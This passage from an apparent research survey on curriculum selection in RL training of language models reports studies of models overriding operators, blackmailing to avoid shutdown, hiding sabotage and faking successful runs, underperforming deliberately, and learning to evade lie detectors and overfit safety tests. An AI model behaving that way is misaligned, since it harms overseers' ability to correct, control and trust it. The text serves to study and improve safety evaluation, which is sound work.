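Safety can also change when no task in the pool is labelled as a safety task. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The rewards predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half the users were *gameable*, meaning they preferred advice that pleased them immediately but harmed them later. The mix of users was fixed, so the study had no adaptive selector, but it shows how much a selector's choice of environment can matter.

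In an environment called Therapy Talk, the model acted as a life coach for people with problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, a general chatbot answered people who were considering something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking to lose weight. The third environment covered political questions. In each environment, the researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users.

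Larger models did less of this harm in Therapy Talk, where the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, but more of it in Action Advice (+0.81) and the political environment (+0.72). The researchers then made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk, one feature at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. To come close to the Therapy Talk result, they also had to describe vulnerable users explicitly and remove the differences in writing style that had revealed who was seeking approval.

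Reward alone wouldn't show which environment was dangerous. Models could earn high rewards from gameable users by encouraging them, but also in harmless ways, such as asking questions about their situation. A selector based on reward could therefore increase the share of either environment without any sign that it was changing the model's safety.

The buffer from on-policy training came from earlier safety training, not model size. In Therapy Talk, two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them very little. But the buffer wasn't visible before on-policy training. Three Qwen chat models started with no difference in how they treated the two groups of users and ended up far apart.

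Most of the seven existing safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test was the main exception. Safer scores on it were associated with less harm in Action Advice (correlation −0.87), but it predicted little in Therapy Talk, although both environments involve giving advice about harmful behaviour. Developers who want safety tests to predict harm from a change in the training mix therefore need tests that resemble the environments in that mix, and need to repeat them during training.

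## When safety tests steer the selection

Developers who repeat a safety test during training will want to act on the results. They can use the test for *validation*, running it on the finished model and discarding the model if it fails. They can include the test in the *reward*. Or they can use the results for *steering*, changing what the model trains on next, for example by choosing more tasks that seem to improve the safety score. Validation is ordinary quality control, and rewarding a model for passing its own safety test is widely seen as risky. The risk of steering is harder to judge because the test results influence what the model learns without entering the reward.

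### What a pass is worth

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview of which safety measures to train on, discusses an example that Matt MacDermott published in 2025. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) A laboratory has a list of training ideas, and 10% of the models trained with them are *aligned*, meaning they have the goals their developers intended. In a test, 90% of aligned models pass and 10% of misaligned ones do. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the laboratory draws ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the model it keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

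Suppose the laboratory includes the test result in the reward. If a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass, training will probably make that change. Every model will then pass, so a pass will provide no information beyond the original 10%.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% depends on the assumption that faking is the easiest way to pass, which isn't always true. The overview describes experiments by FAR, a research organisation, in which a lie detector influenced the training labels. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when there was a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, they lied less than 25% of the time. Training on a test can therefore make it uninformative, but if the test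 is good enough, training on it can also produce the behaviour the developers wanted.

Steering selection with safety tests can resemble either validation or reward. Developers who write all their data mixes in advance, train a separate model on each and keep one that passes are doing validation. Steering is much closer to reward when a selector uses the safety score to choose tasks while a single model trains. If the selector learns which tasks raise the score, it will draw them more often and so raise the score through those tasks' gradients. It has few ways to do this with two tasks in the pool, but with thousands it may be able to combine them into an update close to the one that a direct reward would make.

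Even then, the model can learn a trick for passing the test only if some tasks happen to reward it.

MacDermott's numbers extend easily to the cases in between. Of the 100 models, 82 fail, and only one of those is aligned. Suppose the developers choose new data for the failing models until some pass.

| What happens to the 82 failing models | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| The developers discard them all | 50% |
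| A tenth of them now pass, but none becomes aligned | 35% |
| Half of them now pass, but none becomes aligned | 16% |
| All of them now pass, but none becomes aligned | 10% |
| All of them now pass, and half of the misaligned ones become aligned | about 50% |

If steering makes every model pass, it matches validation only when the new data actually align about half of the misaligned models. We can't tell from the test whether that happened, because the repaired models pass in both of the last two rows.

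### Whether to train on the test anyway

MacDermott concedes that validation achieves little when aligned models are very rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass moves the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, so the model the laboratory keeps has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A published reply to MacDermott argues that some tests are better used in training. It starts from the same rule:

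odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on a test tends to push the ratio towards 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test. In MacDermott's main example, the ratio is 9, so training that makes the test useless is worthwhile only if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. In the weak example, raising the share from 1% to just over 2% would be enough. According to the reply, a test may also be hard to fake early in training, when the model is less capable, and could shape the model's values before they become fixed.

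Both arguments are arithmetically sound. Together, they suggest keeping strong tests for validation and being more willing to train on weak ones, since doing so loses less information. But the benefits described in the reply are hard to confirm, because a developer who has trained on a test needs a different one that still works to find out whether the share of aligned models rose.

The reply also rightly points out that MacDermott's 50% assumes that the ideas on the list succeed or fail independently. Ideas from one laboratory probably have a lot in common. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the laboratory's models are aligned or that none are, so that the average is still 10%. If the laboratory keeps training models until one passes, it will eventually get a passing model even if none of its ideas works. That model has a 35% chance of being aligned. If the first ten models fail before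 one passes, the chance is only 19%.

Validation is also expensive. In the original example, the laboratory trains between five and six models on average for each one that passes, and few developers can afford to discard several frontier models. The reply recommends using good tests on cheaper trial runs to learn which training ideas to drop. The tests still steer training, but the final model is trained from scratch, and the developers choose among a few broad ideas instead of adjusting one model until it passes.

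### How repeated choices use up a test

The calculations so far treat the test's error rates as fixed. A real test is a limited sample of questions, so decisions based on it depend partly on which questions happened to be included.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly this can happen. Its experiment used 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half of the records were training data, and the other half were a *holdout*, reserved for checking results. A simulated analyst kept an attribute only if it correlated strongly enough with the label in both halves, and in the same direction. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout.

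The analyst used the holdout only to decide what to include, and never trained the classifier on it in the usual sense. A selector uses a safety test the same way when it keeps the tasks that seem to help on that test.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on this kind of error. For a test with n independent items, it is:

|average of (chosen model's score − its true pass rate)| ≤ σ × √(2I/n)

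Here σ measures how much the result on one item can vary, and is at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail items. I is the *mutual information* between the choice and the candidates' scores on this sample of items, which is roughly how much the choice depends on chance features of the sample. If the choice has K possible outcomes, I is at most ln K.

Suppose the safety test has 400 items and the developers pick the best of 64 data mixes. Then I is at most ln 64, or 4.16, and the selection can inflate the expected score by at most:

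0.5 × √(2 × 4.16/400) ≈ 0.07

If a selector instead makes a hundred successive choices among eight mixes, there are 8¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the maximum value of I is 100 × ln 8, or about 208. The bound rises to about 0.5, which is too loose to be useful because an average score of 95% would be compatible with a true pass rate below 50%.

| Choices based on the test | Largest possible I | Bound with 400 items | Bound with 4,000 items |
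|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two mixes | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One choice among 64 mixes | 4.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Ten successive choices among eight | 20.8 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| A hundred successive choices among eight | 208 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Making a safety test ten times larger makes up for ten times as many choices by the selector. But a selector that updates its weights at every step can easily make thousands of choices, so a larger test may only delay the problem.

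The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. If all 64 mixes had a true pass rate of 90% and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 3.5 percentage points too high on average, half the bound. Models tend to fail the same hard questions, so the inflation would probably be smaller still.

The bound also tightens when one option is clearly the best, because the choice then hardly depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose one mix would win on 95% of possible samples, and the other 63 are equally likely to win on the rest. Then I is about 0.41 and the bound falls to 0.02. In Russo and Zou's simulations, the bias from picking the highest of 1,000 scores likewise shrank as the one real effect among them grew stronger.

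A selector that has no access to the safety results has an I of zero. One that uses only coding pass rates may damage a model's safety, as the previous section explained, but the safety test can still fully reveal the damage. Connecting the test to the selector may reduce the damage but makes the test a less reliable measure of it.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that lets people consult a holdout many times without overfitting to it. For a safety test, the questions would be divided between an open set, which the selector can use freely, and a hidden set. Thresholdout works as follows:

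1. The selector asks for a model's pass rate, and the program calculates it on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the result from the open set.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the result from the hidden set with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

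The selector learns very little about the hidden questions as long as the open set gives the right answer. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them use up the budget. But the guarantee needs a large holdout to begin with. Under the theorem, a hundred answers accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would require about 1.4 million hidden items. The theorem's constants aren't meant for direct use, and the paper's experiments used 10,000 items, but that is still far more than the 400 in the example.

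Adding noise to answers can reduce error even without other measures. Russo and Zou show that if an analyst gets exact answers to k successive questions, the error can grow as fast as √k. With the right amount of noise in each answer, it grows no faster than the fourth root of k. For a hundred questions, that is a factor of about 3 instead of 10, ignoring constants.

### When new questions give the same wrong answer

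This theory all concerns overfitting to the items in a test. If a model did well on 400 questions by luck, it will do worse on 400 new questions of the same kind, so developers can detect the problem by writing fresh ones. Fresh questions don't help them detect overfitting to what the test measures. A model may learn to behave well in the kind of situation the test contains but still behave badly elsewhere. New questions about the same kind of situation will produce the same reassuring score.

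This happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on three *honeypots*, test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The other two involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

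The researchers first generated new scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data it reached about 1%. But the training didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

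The training scenarios were new, so memorizing test items can't explain the gap between the honeypot and audit results. Another batch of honeypots would probably have shown the same improvement.

Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained this way. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Judging Sonnet 4.5 by the blackmail test alone would have badly misled a developer.

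Training data that looked less like the test worked better. In one dataset, the assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, whereas in the honeypots the model itself faces the dilemma. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of honeypot data, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

The honeypots influenced this dataset too, because the researchers compared many versions of it by honeypot score, which is a manual form of steering. In one comparison, leaving out a final rewrite of the assistant's answers raised the misalignment rate to 19%. Luck in choosing among a few dozen versions could hardly explain differences this large on a test with a few hundred items. Choosing by honeypot score could still favour data that suit honeypots in particular, so the broader assessment is better evidence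 that the advice data helped. Kutasov and colleagues describe this way of working as their standard process. They try possible solutions and look for ones that generalize to a held-out test. A test used this way can influence the choice of training data even if none of its items are included.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also suggests that tests close to the training data are poor guides. Between general pretraining and the final training, a model was trained on documents about AI systems that misbehave. This made the model less aligned in settings that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI. A selector that used the test closest to the training data would have responded to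 a strong signal that had little to do with how the model would behave in use.

### Looking for failures the old test missed

Writing new scenarios is one way to check for overfitting to what a test measures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did this after Anthropic had largely eliminated blackmail in the original test. In one new scenario, an AI agent works on a research project and has already objected to the experiment its team plans to run. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

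Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the earlier honeypots, changed or blocked the experiment without permission in 8 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of these, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and reported a successful run.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results therefore can't rank the models or show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. But they show that a model can pass the original test and still override its operators in a different situation.

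New scenarios may still share the old test's weaknesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether the behavioural measures in Anthropic's report on that later model capture alignment at all. It also notes that the model may recognize when it is being tested, and that the AI judges scoring the model are very similar to it. Adding scenarios won't reveal a blind spot that the judge and the model share.

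### Keeping tests out of training decisions

Outsiders rarely know how much a laboratory's safety tests influenced training. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide later training, so any version it released was bound to pass most of them. In a 2025 criticism of Anthropic's report on the model, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that passing was weak evidence of alignment, since a deceptive model could pass, and so could one that had learned to behave well only in the tested cases.

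Two of the report's co-authors replied. One explained that the assessment relied mostly on active searches for bad behaviour, which adapt to the model, and much less on fixed sets of questions. This makes overfitting to particular questions less likely. But the same co-author conceded that developers who keep training until their best search methods find nothing risk overfitting to those methods in a similar way.

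The other co-author said there had been no "completely strict train-test separation", because Anthropic hadn't held back any test until the end. When a test had strongly influenced training, the team gave other tests more weight in its final judgement. This is sensible but works only if the other tests don't share the first one's weaknesses.

Anthropic deliberately chose not to train Claude 4 on scenarios similar to those in which it resorted to blackmail. Its researchers didn't understand why the model did this, and one co-author said that such training would have been an unacceptably narrow patch. But Anthropic later did something close to that with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Developers may not apply the same principle from one model to the next, so an outsider needs to know what happened in each training run.

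Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that contamination and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it, posed little significant risk. Anthropic discusses the same risks in a later report as part of monitoring the training process.

Safety tests can affect training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can put pressure on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them. A selector adds another way for this to happen. If it uses a score that partly depends on a safety test, the test will influence the training mix even if no safety example enters the training data.

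Nostalgebraist suggests letting some tests give feedback rarely, ideally only once, when the work is finished. But if the model fails, the developers will try to fix it, and the test they had saved for the end will start to guide training. Under the information bound, a single failure passes little information from the test into training, but the total grows with every repair and retest.

A test may lose accuracy even if nobody consults it. In a small experiment with one model in one coding environment, Aether Research's *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one measure of misbehaviour sometimes weakened others not used in training. Checking these held-out measures during a run would help developers notice this sooner, but Aether Research warns that frequent checks can easily turn into optimizing for those measures too.

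## How a student or a teacher can shift the curriculum

In every adaptive system, the selector calculates its scores from the performance of the model in training, often called the *student*. That performance therefore always affects training, whereas a safety test does so only if someone connects it to the selector. A student can change its own future data even if it has no goal or plan. A teacher can also change the student's data, and it has its own reward.

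### How low scores persist

Suppose a model can solve a family of geometry problems but writes its answers in a format that the verifier can't parse. Its measured pass rate is close to zero, so neither GRPO nor a learnability selector gives it much practice on the tasks where it could learn the right format. A broken tool, a short time limit or a missing skill would have the same effect.

A selector can make this kind of delay much longer. Assume, as in the earlier example of a forgotten safety task, that each draw of a task raises the log-odds of passing by p(1 − p). Under uniform sampling, a task that starts at a pass rate of 2% takes about 9 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. Under learnability sampling, the harder task is also drawn less often, so it takes about 45 times as long as the easier one.

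AdaRFT responds to failure by moving to easier problems. Suppose a formatting fault spoils 30% of the model's answers at random. AdaRFT's target difficulty settles where the average reward is one half, which is where the model would solve 71% of the problems without the fault. If the fault spoils more than half of the answers, the average reward can't reach one half, so the target difficulty falls to that of the easiest problems and stays there.

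### Hidden incentives

A model that fails gets easier tasks, and easier tasks bring more reward. Whether training teaches a model to exploit this depends on the learning algorithm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the general problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

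The paper separates three properties of an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would show the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* if not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it shows the behaviour. The recommender's incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others, but it may stay hidden from an algorithm that considers only the current click.

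Krueger and colleagues built two *unit tests*, problems so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that its algorithm reveals. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers average zero and the loss is the squared error, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the next loss, so it lowers the total expected loss over the two steps whenever that variance is greater than about 0.25.

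The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers told the agent to maximize only its current reward, so cooperating counts as failing the test, because the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation.

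Simple learners passed both tests, so their behavior did not reveal the incentive present in both. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, without accounting for the benefit at the next step. In the game, the learning rule likewise credits each move only with the reward from the same round.

The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the outer loop copied them, even though their own learning rule did not reward cooperation. Learners often failed the tests in large populations, which contain more unusual learners. Failures were also more common with shorter intervals,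 which give the outer loop more chances to copy those learners.

Some failures occurred even when the outer loop acted after every step and evaluated each agent on that step alone. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher. Krueger and colleagues found that this correlation can reveal the incentive even without an outer loop. They tested Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each move, and again made it consider only the current reward. Because the agent mostly repeats its last move, its estimate for each move comes largely from rounds that follow the same move. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time.

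### Context swapping

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner arrives after it. Since the outer loop compares learners, cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an outer-loop step after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

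Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

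One possible reason for the failure is that every recommender in the simulation changes its users, whether or not it has an incentive to. When a recommender moves to a new audience, other recommenders may have already made that audience more predictable. In any case, a remedy that passes the unit tests may still fail in a slightly more realistic setting.

### Where a curriculum resembles an outer loop

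Like population-based training, a curriculum selector measures a model over many updates and acts on the results. Population-based training also chooses which learners to keep, so it preserves any habit that raises a learner's score. A selector with a fixed formula chooses only tasks, so even if a model's failures lead to easier tasks, the selector doesn't copy the versions of the model that failed most.

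GRPO gives further protection because it compares rollouts on the same task in the same round, which hides the incentive to fail but doesn't remove it. If one rollout fails and the selector then chooses easier tasks, the whole model gets those tasks, and the failed rollout receives no credit for them. Its advantage is negative if other rollouts in the group passed.

An algorithm that compares rewards with a running average over all tasks would be more exposed. When the selector moves to easier tasks, rewards rise above the average, and the algorithm reinforces whatever the model is doing at the time, including any habit that caused the move. A similar correlation caused the error in Q-learning. None of these studies tested this effect with a curriculum.

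Developers can also create an outer loop by launching several runs and continuing the one with the highest training reward. Suppose two runs produce equally capable models, each passing 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If the first run's selector has drifted to a mix with 90% easy tasks, its average reward is 0.84. If the second run's mix has 10% easy tasks, its average is 0.36. Choosing by training reward would favour the first run, and over repeated choices it would favour any behaviour that makes the curriculum easier. Comparing both models on the same fixed tasks would remove this advantage.

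The effects above need no intent, but Jang, Falck, Braun and colleagues showed in 2026 that researchers can build models that resist reinforcement learning by deliberately underperforming.

### A teacher that builds mazes

A teacher has its own reward, so its incentives need separate attention. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a teacher to design mazes. A simple option is to reward the teacher when the student fails, but then the teacher's best strategy is to wall off the goal. Generating mazes at random avoids that problem but seldom produces much structure.

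Their method, PAIRED, uses three players. The *protagonist* is the student. The *adversary* is the teacher, which designs the mazes. The *antagonist* is a second agent that attempts the same mazes and works on the adversary's side. The adversary and the antagonist both learn to maximize the protagonist's regret, and the protagonist learns to minimize it:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

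The table shows, for three hypothetical mazes, what a teacher would earn under each reward.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Reward for student failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Goal behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher rewarded for failure does best with the impossible maze, while PAIRED's adversary does best with the hard but solvable one. Once the protagonist can solve that maze too, the regret disappears and the adversary has to find a harder one. To reduce noise in the adversary's reward, PAIRED lets both agents attempt each maze several times and subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. PAIRED's students did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed mazes than students trained on random mazes or by a teacher rewarded for failure.

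Like the max-latest estimate, this measure of regret gives no credit for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet. The adversary is rewarded for the gap between the two agents' performance, whether or not practice can close it, and gets no direct reward when the protagonist learns.

### When regret can't shrink

Even a perfect measure of regret can leave a student stuck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at one end of the crossbar, but the agent can't see which. It gets 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, for an average of 0. An agent that knew the goal's location would get 1, so regret always stays at 1. In the example's ordinary mazes, the highest reward is 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9 even for an agent that always fails.

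A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones. The resulting policy still satisfies the minimax regret objective, because no policy can have a smaller worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*. The hidden ice discussed earlier distorted what the agent learned to do, whereas here the agent behaves as well as possible in T-mazes but gets too little training on other mazes.

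Their remedy is called ReMiDi (refining minimax regret distributions):

1. A regret-based selector trains the agent for a fixed time and collects high-regret levels in a buffer.
2. The selector starts a new buffer and rejects any level that the agent couldn't distinguish from those in earlier buffers at any point in the episode.
3. The agent trains on the new levels, but only on the parts of each episode that it can distinguish from earlier levels.
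4. The process repeats, for example four times.

After the first stage, the selector rejects further T-mazes because they look the same to the agent as those in the first buffer, so it has to choose ordinary mazes. The agent's behaviour in T-mazes doesn't change, so in theory the agent keeps the original worst-case guarantee while its worst regret on other levels falls or stays the same.

In one experiment, an agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed the agent which lever was correct and others hid it, and rewards were multiplied by ten when it was hidden. A guess on those levels earns about −9.7 on average, against a possible 10, so the regret is 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained its agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. The agent learned to guess, and did no better than guessing when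 the answer was visible. The agent trained with ReMiDi guessed equally well and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

The same thing happened with simulated robots. Some levels required a robot to walk despite disturbances to its movements, while others required it to guess one arbitrary action. In walking tests, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR, and three other robots also did much better with ReMiDi.

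The researchers designed these settings to produce regret stagnation, which they note has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest that imperfect regret estimates may have helped prevent it. Better estimates could therefore make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing whether an episode could have occurred in an earlier level, which is easy to calculate in a small simulator but would be much harder for a language model's tasks.

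### A teacher that earns reward for improvement

If regret can reward a teacher for tasks that teach nothing, an obvious alternative is to reward it for the student's improvement. ACTOR-CURATOR does this for language models. Its selector, the *curator*, is a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the problems. At each step, the system draws a batch of candidates from a fixed distribution, and the curator chooses which of them the student will train on. After the student's update, the system estimates the usefulness of each chosen problem:

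utility = evaluation share × average of (new probability / old probability × advantage)

The evaluation share is how often the problem would occur in the mix that the developers care about. The average is over the student's rollouts on the problem, and the two probabilities are those of the same rollout after and before the update. If the update made good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, the utility is positive. The system divides each estimate by the problem's chance of selection, since it gets no information about the problems it didn't choose. In the basic version of the algorithm, the curator's sampling probabilities then change as follows:

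new sampling probability ∝ old sampling probability × e^(η × estimated utility)

A minimum sampling probability in this version keeps every problem available.

Gu and colleagues compared the curator with uniform sampling and two other adaptive selectors. The table shows the highest score each method reached within 100 steps of training a three-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Better of the two other selectors | ACTOR-CURATOR |
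|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The clearest gains were on Countdown and ARC-1D. On MATH500, uniform sampling was slightly better, and the gain on AIME 2024 was two problems out of 30. The curator added about 9% to the training time.

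In principle, a teacher rewarded for a student's improvement gains nothing by making the student worse and then repairing the damage, because the improvements over all steps add up to the final performance minus the initial performance. But the curator gets feedback only on problems it has just selected. Suppose a student loses ten points on a problem while practising others, then regains them when the problem returns. The curator records the gain but not the loss, so it could earn reward repeatedly for a problem that the student keeps forgetting. This is an inference from the feedback rule, and the paper reports no such cycle.

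Luck can also inflate the estimate, because it is computed from the same rollouts that were used to update the student. Gu and colleagues state that the estimate is correct on average, but this requires the updated student to be independent of those rollouts. If the correct answer to a problem were random, the update would make the lucky answers more likely, and this would register as improvement in the estimate. The puzzles and maths problems in the experiments have fixed answers, so this probably mattered little there. On noisy tasks, a curator could end up choosing problems that produce large gradients but teach nothing.

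The paper acknowledges that the method needs a reliable reward. If the student could exploit the verifier, the curator would also earn reward for selecting problems on which the student is learning to cheat.

### Models that write their own tasks

A language model can also write new tasks instead of choosing from a pool. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes short Python programs and inputs. As the solver, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or works out the program from examples. Python runs the code to check that each task is valid and each answer is correct. The proposer gets no reward when the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 − r, where r is the solver's measured success rate.

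The paper describes this as rewarding tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula favours harder ones. If the solver makes n attempts at a task with true pass rate p, the proposer's expected reward is:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is highest at a pass rate of about 26%, and with more attempts it peaks at a lower pass rate. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, confirmed that the tasks became harder during training. They also tried a reward that peaks at a 50% pass rate, which reduced the final validation accuracy by 2%.

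Using one model for both roles creates a hidden incentive of the kind that Krueger and colleagues describe. The stated objective adds the proposer's reward to λ times the solver's. For a task that the solver sometimes passes, the total is:

(1 − p) + λp

If λ is less than 1, this total rises when the solver fails more often. The training algorithm doesn't optimize for this incentive, because it credits the proposer's reward to the task text and the solver's reward to the answer text. But an outer loop that selected runs by total reward could reveal it.

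Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model with eight billion parameters occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought during this training, and they call for more work on safety. Without a comparison run on human-written tasks, we can't tell whether the self-written curriculum contributed to them.

### When the solver also supplies the answers

Python can check a program, but ordinary maths questions have no such automatic check, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) relies on agreement among a model's own answers. One model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. If a is the share of the Solver's answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|a − 1/2|, minus a penalty for repetition. The Solver then trains on questions where three to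 seven of its ten answers match the label.

A model with four billion parameters improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on maths benchmarks over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. Over the first three rounds, label accuracy, judged against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The labels are the Solver's most common answers, which are naturally wrong more often when the questions are harder.

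Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. In a separate check with a different judge, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. Results were worse when one model filled both roles. It peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate in every round than when the roles were separate.

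The Challenger can also earn a high reward for a question that is flawed rather than hard. If a question has two reasonable readings and the Solver chooses each half the time, the agreement is 50% and the reward is at its maximum. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguity. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

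Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter were valid. By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Huang and colleagues had argued that the filter also serves as quality control, because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question. The filter does remove questions with scattered answers, but it also removes clear questions that the Solver nearly always answers the same way. It still helped in R-Zero's early rounds, where training without it lowered the maths average from 49.1 to 47.4.

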